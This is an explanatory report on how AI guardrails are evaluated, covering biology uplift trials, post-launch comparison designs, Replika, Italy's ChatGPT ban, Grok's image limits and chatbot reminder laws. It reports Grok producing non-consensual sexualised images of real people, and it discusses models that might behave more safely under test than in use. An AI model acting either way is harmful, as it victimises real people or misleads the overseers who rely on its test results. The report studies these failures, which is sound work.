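*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends an equivalence test in such cases. Before seeing the data, researchers choose the largest uplift they could tolerate, then check whether the results rule out anything larger. The laboratory trial would pass if that limit were five but fail if it were two.

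In the worked example, if 1% of 100 attempts a year succeed without AI, the same interval of ratios (0.24 to 2.62) gives between 0.24 and 2.62 expected successes a year with an unguarded assistant. The effect of AI could therefore range from 0.76 fewer successes to 1.62 more. The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation assumes that real attackers would gain as much from AI as the volunteers did. The trial studied only novices, supplied the materials and a working laboratory, and kept the tasks separate. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

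### Why the result ages

The confidence interval applies to the models people used in the summer of 2025. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and participants had GPT-5, the most important of them, for only about the last two weeks.

Better models could change the result if the novices failed because the chatbots gave them bad advice, but might not help much if the novices lacked manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to find out why they failed. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have completed one computer-based planning step correctly. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those finished the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%, rather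 than the 21% implied by the original figures. The 2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

In a post for the research group METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, proposes repeating such trials about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year. Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a company can reverse, because the evidence may arrive months after the model's release.

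*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests filling the gaps with a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. That would be much faster, but it needs data from many past trials, and few exist so far. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes another trial, in which 157 people took on cybersecurity challenges with or without AI. The biology results also suggest that the link between benchmark scores and uplift may be weak. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the laboratory trial, had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

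### How far to trust the estimate

Much of the misuse model consists of expert guesses, and the laboratory trial gave an unusual chance to check some of them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The forecasters included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

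| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the subject best but their forecasts were the furthest off, although with only 17 of them the comparison between groups is noisy. They were more accurate about how much AI would help. Dividing their median forecast with AI by their median forecast without it gives an uplift of about 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters and 1.4 estimated by the pooled analysis of the trial. An expert can therefore be badly wrong about how hard a task is and still be roughly right about how much AI helps with it.

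In biology, the guesses may be too weak to support a numerical limit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applied SaferAI's approach to cyber attacks and biological weapons, and found the biological evidence too limited to justify one.

The estimate also depends on testers who resemble real misusers or are better at the task. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to hire skilled testers, pay them large sums for success, drop those who perform poorly and exclude anyone with shares in the company. These testers are probably more able than the average novice, but a small team may still miss something that thousands of users would find. Experts also have to guess at the effect of any illegal methods that testers can't use. The case doesn't cover a skilled group with more money.

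A further assumption is that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. Some models can tell the two apart, and a model that refused more often under test would make its safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues consider this unlikely, both because a model would have no reason to help a novice cause a disaster and because models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The second judgement was about the models of early 2025, and a developer would have to make it again for each new model.

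Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but they think an uncertain model is generally more useful than no model. Defenders of the approach add that explicit guesses can be checked and corrected. Murray and colleagues point out that a claim that AI will "significantly" increase damage is very hard to prove wrong. If a model instead predicts a tenfold increase and the yearly damage figures don't change, analysts know they have to revise it.

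Parry and colleagues saw this happen on a small scale. The median forecaster put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage at 0.3% before the trial's results came out and 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so the agreement doesn't prove that they became more accurate.

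The defenders' reply is strongest for estimates in the middle of the chain, such as novices' success rates, which a new trial can test within months. It is much weaker for the final estimate of outbreak risk, because having no outbreak in 2028 would be almost equally likely whether the risk was 0.2%, 0.3% or 1%.

A wrong guess matters more for some uses of the estimate than for others. The table below shows the worked example with one assumption changed at a time.

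| Change | No AI | Unguarded | Guarded | Share of AI's added risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 1,000 attempts a year, not 100 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 50% |
| A fifth of users fall back, not half | 1 | 3 | 2.6 | 20% |
| AI also brings in 50 more attempts | 1 | 4.5 | 3 | 43% |

A tenfold error in the estimated number of attempts does not change the estimated share of risk that a filter removes, and neither does an error in the damage per successful attempt. A developer comparing how much risk two filters remove therefore does not need good estimates of either number, and should focus on measuring how many users each filter stops. Checking whether the total risk is below a fixed limit, as a regulator might want to do, requires every number in the calculation, including those that nobody can yet measure.

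## Measuring effects after launch

After launching a guardrail, a company can replace some of its earlier guesses with counts of what happened, but it still needs a comparison group. If it switches on the parental alert for every family on the same day, it can only compare this year with last year. Switching it on later for some families takes little extra effort, and those families can serve as the comparison group until then.

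### Four ways to build a comparison

In a randomised staged rollout, the company chooses at random who gets the guardrail first. It might divide a country into 40 regions, launch the alert in 20 of them and add the other 20 six months later. For those six months it is running an ordinary randomised trial, so this design gives the most trustworthy results of the four. Companies often launch features in stages anyway to catch bugs, but if they start with volunteers or one small market, the early users differ from everyone else.

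Often a regulator or manager chooses where and when a guardrail takes effect, so the rollout isn't random. Researchers can then measure the change in the treated group and subtract the change in an untreated group over the same period. Economists call this difference-in-differences.

An interrupted time series needs no untreated group. Researchers take, say, three years of monthly counts from before the launch, project the trend forward and measure how far the later counts differ from it.

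A synthetic comparison group is a weighted mix of untreated places. If no single country resembles Italy, a mix of half Spain, a third France and a sixth Austria might have followed the same path as Italy for years before the launch. The gap that opens between Italy and the mix after the launch is the estimated effect.

| Design | What has to be true | Signs that it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised staged rollout | The launch doesn't affect people who are still waiting | Waiting teenagers have heard about the alert and tell the chatbot less |
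| Before-and-after comparison with an untreated group | Without the guardrail, both groups would have changed by the same amount | The groups were drifting apart before the launch, or a made-up launch date also produces an "effect" |
| Interrupted time series | The old trend would have continued, and nothing else changed at the same time | The break starts before the launch, or also appears in something the guardrail can't affect, such as sports injuries |
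| Synthetic comparison group | The mix would have kept matching, and the launch didn't affect the places in it | The match is poor before the launch, or untreated places show gaps just as large |

These checks can expose a false assumption but can't prove a true one, because the assumption concerns something that never happened.

### A worked example

Suppose the company launches the alert in only some regions. The invented figures below show cases of self-harm needing intensive care, per 100,000 teenagers, in the six months before the launch and the six months after.

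| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with the alert | 20 | 14 | 6 fewer |
| Other regions | 20 | 18 | 2 fewer |

A company that looked only at the launch regions would report 6 fewer cases. But the rate also fell by 2 where there was no alert, perhaps because of a new helpline or the school holidays. The estimated effect is therefore:

(14 − 20) − (18 − 20) = −4

The alert prevented about 4 cases per 100,000 if the launch regions would otherwise have improved by 2, as the other regions did. Earlier data can test this assumption. Suppose the rate in the launch regions had already dropped from 23 to 20 in the previous six months, while the other regions stayed at 20. The launch regions were then already improving by 3 more than the others. If that difference had continued, the alert would account for only 1 of the 4. This can easily happen when a company launches first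 in regions where self-harm has just peaked, because a more normal half-year usually follows an unusually bad one.

Chance adds more uncertainty. With a million teenagers in each group, the 95% range would run from about 9 fewer cases per 100,000 to 1 more, so this design needs as many participants as a trial does.

### The removal of erotic role-play from Replika

Replika is an AI companion app, and many users regard their companion as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users worldwide, so companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject".

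Because the removal was global, there were no untreated users to compare with. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. They compared these with posts from the same weeks of 2022 and from the weeks around a different Replika update. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the removal, but fell by 1 point in 2022 and by 4 points around the other update, so the estimated effect was 12 to 15 points.

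Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, and their share of all posts rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%. People were also posting four times as much, so the number of such posts per day rose about twentyfold. Neither figure measures the share of users whose mental health got worse, because the posts came only from people who chose to write on Reddit.

De Freitas and colleagues accept that this design can't establish causation, so they also ran a randomised experiment with 320 users of companion apps. Some imagined an update that made their companion cold, and others imagined one that changed nothing. On a 100-point scale of how much they expected to mourn, the first group scored 51 and the second 8. An option to return to the old version lowered the first figure to 39. In March 2023, Replika had let users who joined before February restore their companion's old behaviour.

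The experiment makes a causal link more plausible, although people may misjudge how they would react to a real loss. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) later found that Replika's removal of the feature provoked stronger signs of loss than OpenAI's change to GPT-5 did. All of this evidence concerns a side effect. It doesn't show whether the guardrail achieved its purpose of reducing the number of minors who saw sexual content, so it can't settle whether the removal did more good than harm.

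### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, the same Italian authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and lifted the ban in late April. The ban suited a before-and-after comparison because it had a clear start date and neighbouring countries had no such ban. Two economists used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe.

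In their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more than 8,000 users and reported that output fell by about half for two working days. That figure was based only on how often people released finished software, and it applied only to users who listed an employer or other organisation. Three broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

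The paper that replaced it, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users and found that the ban had no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, possibly because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code. *Beyond Code* (2025), by another team, estimated an immediate 8.7% drop in productivity.

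Analyses of one ban found a fall of half, no overall change and a fall of 9%. They differed in whom they studied, what they counted and which days they covered. The 2024 paper has the most thorough checks. Italian programmers were not already diverging from those in the comparison countries before the ban, repeating the analysis with made-up ban dates produced no similar pattern, and leaving out any one comparison country made little difference. These checks support the comparison but can't show which outcome matters most.

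Many Italians also looked for ways around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky built a synthetic comparison group from other EU countries and found that Google searches for VPNs, services that can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on a relative 100-point scale on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, a hard-to-block route into an anonymity network, was about 9% higher over the week. Because some people evaded the ban, the productivity estimates may understate the effect of actually losing ChatGPT. To limit this problem, *Beyond Code* used only the first week, although people seem to have been looking for workarounds from the first working day. None of these papers measured whether the ban protected anyone's privacy.

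### The limits on Grok's image editing

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of his social network X can call on it publicly, and after it gained image editing in December 2025, people used it to undress strangers in photographs. On 9 January 2026, xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers but did not apply this limit to the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January, the company announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

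Several outside groups then checked the results.

- AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) provides a baseline. Of 20,000 images that Grok posted on X between 25 December and 1 January, 53% showed people in minimal attire. An update by AI Forensics put the figure below 10% by 13–14 January.
- Nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person did not consent. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused near-identical requests.
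- Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined 50,041 public conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok made an image. In about 3%, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced it.

The limits probably contributed to the large fall on X during January. But the figure was already low by the day of the second announcement, so the subscription rule, an unannounced change or the public outcry may explain part of it. An interrupted time series can't separate the effects of causes that occur within five days of one another.

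The compliance rate in the Reuters test fell from 82% to 67%, but a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The reporters also made no requests before the limits took effect, and their deliberately provocative prompts don't show how often ordinary users get such images.

The difference between 53% and 3% does not measure a fall in abuse, because the two studies counted different things. AI Forensics' 53% covered anyone in minimal attire, which could include invented people or users' own photographs, whereas the 3% from Fontana and colleagues covered only sexualised images that users had requested of real people. Fontana and colleagues collected no data from before the limits, so their study shows how much abuse remained but not how much the limits prevented. It also found that nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so action against repeat offenders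 might reduce abuse considerably.

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June 2026 journalists at Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still available on Grok's website. This shows that the company was removing such images poorly, but some of them may have predated the January limits. The company could largely settle whether those limits worked by counting the same kind of request in its own logs for December, January and February. It may have to answer in court, since Virginia and Oregon filed lawsuits in November 2026, still unresolved, alleging that the companies behind Grok misled consumers about its safeguards (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026).

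### Displacement

The January limits applied to Grok on X, but AI Forensics reported that Grok's own website and app could generate far more explicit images, including full nudity. Some users may have moved there, where outsiders see less, and none of the checks above measured how many did.

Displacement can be expressed as a share:

displacement rate = extra harm elsewhere ÷ harm removed from the product

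Suppose a launch region has a million teenagers. Compared with the other regions, injuries fall by 100 among teenagers who use the company's chatbot and rise by 60 among those who have switched to other chatbots. The displacement rate is 60%, and the alert has prevented 40 injuries, or 4 per 100,000 teenagers, rather than the 100 the company would claim if it counted only its own users.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) looked for displacement across websites. In April 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent. Within a week, MrDeepfakes, a large deepfake site, announced its closure. The researchers followed three other forums for 48 weeks. To estimate how many deepfake posts and requests each forum would have had without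 these events, they built a synthetic comparison group from the forum's other kinds of pornography. Deepfake activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three forums.

The result is good evidence that the forums did not shrink, but weaker evidence that MrDeepfakes users moved to them. Activity on one forum began rising before the vote and the closure, so something else must have started that increase. Deepfake tools were also improving, which could raise the number of deepfakes without affecting other pornography. The synthetic group would not account for this. The study also didn't subtract the posts that disappeared with MrDeepfakes, so it can't give a displacement rate.

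People are less likely to switch when they see no substitute. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the backlash. A few users considered switching to a competitor, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, but many felt that their companion could not exist outside OpenAI's product. A parental alert is probably an intermediate case, since a teenager can open another chatbot in a minute but may be attached to the first one.

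To measure whether the alert drives teenagers to rival chatbots, researchers could recruit a panel of teenagers in the launch and waiting regions before the launch, and ask them every few months which chatbots they use and what they discuss with them. If use of rival products rises only in the launch regions, the alert is the likely cause. Hospital records covering all teenagers in a region would include injuries among those who had switched. Data on website visits and searches for workarounds are cheaper to collect, but they can't show whether teenagers who leave come to harm, and some may even end up with a better-protected chatbot.

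### Incident reports and usage monitoring

Companies and regulators also learn from incident reports, which describe particular cases of harm, and from software that monitors conversations for signs of danger. Both can reveal problems nobody had thought to measure. For example, one parent's account of an alert that went to a violent ex-partner would justify an immediate change to the product. But neither source can easily show whether harm is rising or falling.

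Forty reports of self-harm would be alarming for a product with 10,000 teenage users but might be fewer than expected for one with 10 million. To be useful, a count of reports therefore has to come with the number of users, and preferably the number of conversations about self-harm.

Under-reporting is harder to fix. Parents may never learn that their child has talked to a chatbot, and people in fake sexual images may not know the images exist. Others may expect reporting to achieve nothing. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on X in which reports of non-consensual sexual images led to no removals within three weeks, while copyright complaints about such images got them removed quickly. Victims who discover this have a reason to file a copyright claim instead, and those claims won't appear in a count of abuse reports.

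The share of cases that people report can also change because of the guardrail itself. In this invented example, the alert makes more parents aware of the chatbot's role:

| | Injuries | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| After the alert | 160 | 25% | 40 |

If reports double while injuries fall by a fifth, a regulator who relies on the reports might order the company to withdraw a guardrail that is working.

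Automated monitoring has the same weakness. The classifier that Fontana and colleagues used on Grok's public images flagged 2,643 conversations, but a human reviewer confirmed only 1,526. Without the review, their estimate would have been 5.3% instead of 3%. A company that installs a more sensitive classifier will see its count jump even if users behave as before. To keep its counts comparable over time, it can run the old and new classifiers side by side for a few months. It can also have people review a random monthly sample of conversations by the same rules, including some that no classifier flagged.

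Complaints also need careful interpretation, because their number is not a reliable measure of how a model has changed. Thousands of users protested that OpenAI's newer models had lost the empathy of GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored 2,100 replies from three of the company's models and found no significant difference in empathy. The users' distress was real, and the study's 14 test scenarios may have missed what they valued.

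Public records of AI incidents are still patchy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor whose entry *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of the Reuters investigation. Such records partly reflect what journalists choose to cover. Bengio and colleagues find that cases of harm from AI-generated content, such as scams and fake intimate images, are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

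Medicine has a more established system, in which drug companies must report serious suspected side effects to regulators. Regulators treat a cluster of reports as a reason to investigate, not as a measure of how often the side effect occurs. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to report incidents, but mainly those involving catastrophic risks, so it would usually not cover a teenager's injury after a conversation with a chatbot. Useful reports about the alert would need to record which version of the chatbot the teenager used, whether the alert was on, whether it went off and how the person reporting learned of the injury.

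## Guardrails adopted without evidence

A guardrail can become law before anyone has tested it. Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner over many conversations. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Some of the laws also require companies to repeat the notice during long conversations. Lawmakers had no direct evidence that repeating the notice reduces harm, and two researchers have since argued that it could cause harm.

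### What the reminder laws require

*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (State of New York, 2025) has applied since November 2025 to systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. The company must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. This notice must appear when an interaction begins, although once a day is enough, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The company also needs a protocol for detecting suicidal messages and referring users to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

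California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, is narrower. Its three-hour reminder, which must also tell users to take a break, goes only to those the company knows are minors. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill removed the reminder for other users and replaced required outside audits with self-reporting.

Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, goes further by requiring the notice at least every three hours for all users and every hour for known minors (Bot Mutiny, *Washington Will Bar AI Companion Bots From Guilt-Tripping Kids*, 2026).

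| Law | Who gets repeated reminders | How often | Evidence the company must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Every user | Every 3 hours | None |
| California, SB 243 | Known minors | Every 3 hours | Yearly report on crisis referrals and protocols, from July 2027 |
| Washington, from January 2027 | Every user | Every 3 hours, or hourly for minors | Published number of crisis referrals |
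| California, Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Children | "Periodically" | Risk assessments, compliance audits, tests of the interface |

The California law uses the phrase "evidence-based methods" only for how companies measure suicidal ideation. The yearly report may include only the items the law lists, and reminders are not among them, so a company that found its reminders were upsetting teenagers could not say so in its report.

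In September 2026 California's governor signed Adam's Law, which repeals the three-hour reminder (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The bill requires a notice in language suited to children, "reinforced periodically during extended interactions", with no set interval (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). It also limits children's sessions to one hour unless a parent changes the setting, so few children would have reached a three-hour reminder anyway. Companies will have to test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the features do any good.

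The repeal takes effect in January 2027 and the replacement in July, which seems to leave six months with no duty to repeat the notice. A comparison of California with New York during that gap could be hard to interpret, because a second New York law on chatbots and minors starts on the same day as the repeal and companies may keep their reminders running anyway.

### The argument against reminders

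Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, published *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. It is an opinion paper that draws on other people's studies, although The Independent calls it a study in the headline of *One of the key ways that we protect people from AI*. In public accounts of the paper, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite no evidence from comparing people who got reminders with people who didn't.

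The laws assume that people become dependent on a chatbot partly because they forget that it isn't human. Several studies have found that people who are attached to a chatbot know that it isn't. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) reports much the same of teenagers, whose knowledge that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress. This is good evidence that knowledge alone doesn't prevent attachment. It is weaker evidence that reminders do nothing, because a reminder can change what people do without telling them anything new, as a speed limit sign may slow drivers who already know the limit.

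Reminding people that they are talking to a chatbot could deepen their attachment to it. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Campos-Castillo argues that people confide in chatbots "precisely because they know it isn't human" and so expect no judgement or gossip. Confiding in someone tends to increase closeness, so reminders might lead people to confide more and feel closer to the chatbot.

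This is the weakest part of the argument because other findings contradict it or show no difference. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment with only 22 participants, in which people confided more in a chatbot introduced as human. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) cites Ho and colleagues, who found that confiding had similar effects whether people believed their partner was a chatbot or a person.

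The last worry is distress. People who get comfort from a chatbot may also feel sad that it isn't a person, which researchers call a "bittersweet paradox". One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) wrote of being "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" and of having no one else. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human could bring on that sadness when the user is already low. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that a few users might try to "join" the chatbot by killing themselves, and they point to the final message of a young person who died. But in *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026), Campos-Castillo accepts that outside stress and mental illness may explain both heavy chatbot use and the wish to escape reality. Such cases, like incident reports, justify research but can't show how common the danger is.

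The wording of reminders probably matters too. In the same interview, Campos-Castillo quotes New York's law as requiring a statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". The enacted section on notifications requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human, which users may find easier to accept. She and Laestadius don't oppose all reminders, but they want research on how to phrase them, when to send them and when to withhold them.

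### The case for reminders

Assemblymember Alex Bores, who supported the New York law, argues in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human anyway, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". The finding that attached users already know they are talking to an AI therefore weakens his argument less than it first appears to.

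The best experimental support comes from *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026). University students spent 15 minutes exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner whose answers had been written beforehand by a person or a language model. In one of the two experiments, with 334 students, the researchers randomly described the partner as a human or an AI, regardless of which was true. Students who thought they were talking to an AI wrote shorter replies and felt less close to it, although some closeness still developed.

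The experiment supports telling people at the outset that they are talking to an AI. Reminding someone who already knows this, three hours into a conversation with a companion they have used for two years, is a different intervention. The experiment also excluded people with mental health problems, the group Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about most.

Some users may not know that they are talking to an AI. ConnectSafely's *AI Isn’t Human, But It Can Feel as Though It Is* cites an assessment of AI toys which found that young children can't reliably tell AI from real people. The American Psychological Association has encouraged developers to build in regular reminders, according to The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026).

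A reminder might also help by getting people to stop chatting. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a trial with 12,365 French adults. Half held personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, and the rest carried on as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but ended up lonelier and less satisfied with life, and spent less time with friends and family. Reminders could undo some of this if they cut long sessions short, but that is a guess, because the trial didn't include any. Such an effect would support advising people to take a break, which New York's law doesn't require.

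### The experiment that would decide

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still suggests periodic reminders but notes that such measures need testing where people will use them. These tests are not especially difficult to design.

Researchers would recruit adults who already have long sessions with a companion app and show them all a notice at the start that the companion is an AI. They would then randomly assign each participant to receive an hourly message stating that the companion isn't human, a message suggesting a break, both, or neither. Comparing the four groups would let researchers separate the effect of being reminded from the effect of being interrupted.

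After at least four weeks, the researchers would compare loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Fang and colleagues measured all four in their trial of ChatGPT. The researchers would also ask participants how they felt just after a message, and track how much participants confided and whether they moved to another chatbot.

For an outcome measured on a scale, the sample size is:

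people per group = 2 × (a + b)² ÷ d²

Here a and b are the same values as in the formula for rare injuries (1.96 and 0.84), and d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. If d is 0.1, the trial needs about 1,570 people with the reminder and 1,570 without. The same 3,140 people can also be used to test the break message, because the two messages are assigned randomly and independently.

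The main dispute is whether reminders hurt isolated people more than others. If half the participants are isolated, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in the effect of reminders between the two halves takes about 12,600 people, four times as many as detecting an average effect of that size. The French trial had almost 12,600 participants.

A trial of reminders needs far fewer people if it recruits heavy users. If only 5% of an app's users talk long enough to see a reminder, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations on them would shrink to 0.005 across all users. A trial of all users would then need 400 times as many people as a trial of that 5% to detect the effect.

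A smaller trial could test whether reminders do more damage in the middle of an upsetting conversation than in an idle one. Each time a reminder fell due, the app would randomly show or skip it, and researchers would compare the next hour of conversation across thousands of such moments.

A company couldn't run either trial on New Yorkers, because state law requires the reminder for every user. California has only ever required the repeated reminder for minors, so adults there could take part. The lawmakers would be right if dependence fell and isolated users were no more distressed. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would be right if the isolated users became lonelier, regardless of the effect on the average user.

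### Labels on AI-generated content

Labels on AI-generated content rest on a similar hope, that people will respond more carefully once they know AI made it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, and its preamble mentions the risk of misinformation and manipulation at scale.

*AI Watermarking* (2026) sorted legislative documents on AI disclosure by what they require. Fourteen require companies that provide models to add disclosures, and 26 require people who use the models to do so. Seventeen cover any use of AI tools, however slight. Most leave the form of the disclosure open, and only 5 name a specific mechanism, so legislators often can't know what the label will look like or what effect it will have.

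Experiments have tested labels by showing people the same content with and without one. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. More than 90% of the readers who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far readers' opinions moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

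*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in Britain and the United States. Labelling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. It was not very useful, because it appeared whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it.

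Suppose that 60% of readers believe a true headline and 40% believe a false one. If a label lowers both figures by 3 percentage points, to 57% and 37%, readers are no better at telling the headlines apart, though the label would look successful to anyone who measured only belief in the false one.

The two results may differ because readers can judge the reasons in a policy argument for themselves, but mostly have to trust whoever wrote a headline. Neither experiment tested that explanation. Both also showed people the labels in a survey, and someone scrolling through a busy feed might not notice them.

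How well labels work therefore depends on the purpose of the rule. If the purpose is to be honest about where content came from, a label works when people notice and believe it. Kleinert and colleagues also found that a label can change how people feel about a conversation partner. But the findings of Gallegos and colleagues give little support to a labeling law meant to protect voters from persuasive AI messages. A law meant to reduce belief in falsehoods could reduce belief in accurate articles written with some help from AI just as much, especially if it covers any use of AI tools. People who intend to deceive also have a strong reason to leave the label off.

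### Five ways an untested guardrail can fail

The two cases suggest five kinds of failure, each of which leaves a sign that somebody could look for.

| Failure | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Readers believe the label and are just as persuaded | Outcomes match those of a comparison group, in a study large enough to detect a worthwhile effect |
| Harm to the people it targets | A reminder makes an isolated user feel lonelier | Vulnerable users do worse than similar people without the guardrail |
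| Blocked help | A chatbot can't use what a teenager told it last week | A review of blocked cases finds that many were legitimate |
| False confidence | A company cites its number of crisis referrals as proof of safety | People point to compliance figures when somebody asks about harm |
| Lock-in | A later law leaves an untested rule in place | New evidence appears and nobody has a duty to review the rule |

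An average can hide harm to the target group. In a hypothetical example, a reminder helps most users a little but hurts the isolated users it targets.

| | Users | Severely distressed without reminders | Severely distressed with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not isolated | 9,000 | 360 (4%) | 270 (3%) |
| Isolated | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 150 (15%) |
| All | 10,000 | 460 | 420 |

A company that looked only at the bottom row would report that reminders work, even though distress had risen by half among the people who most needed protection. Researchers would see that rise only if they decided in advance to report on isolated users separately. In a real case, Replika's removal of erotic role-play, a protective change seems to have distressed attached users.

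New York's second chatbot law may prevent chatbots from helping minors at risk of suicide. New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) bars companies from offering minors a chatbot that uses information about their mental health from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before. The rule is presumably meant to stop chatbots from exploiting what children confide. Read literally, though, it would also stop a chatbot from considering a teenager's suicidal message from Monday when the same teenager asks on Wednesday how many painkillers are safe. Adam's Law also switches off a chatbot's memory for children by default, but it exempts information needed to keep the child safe. New York's attorney general can issue rules under *S. 9051-B* and might use them to address the problem.

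Reporting duties can also create false confidence. A rise in crisis referrals is as ambiguous as a rise in incident reports, and the count doesn't measure whether any of those users got help. The audits under Adam's Law check whether a company has followed the law, so a company could pass every audit with a safeguard that makes no difference. Parents may also supervise less closely if they think the state has dealt with the problem.

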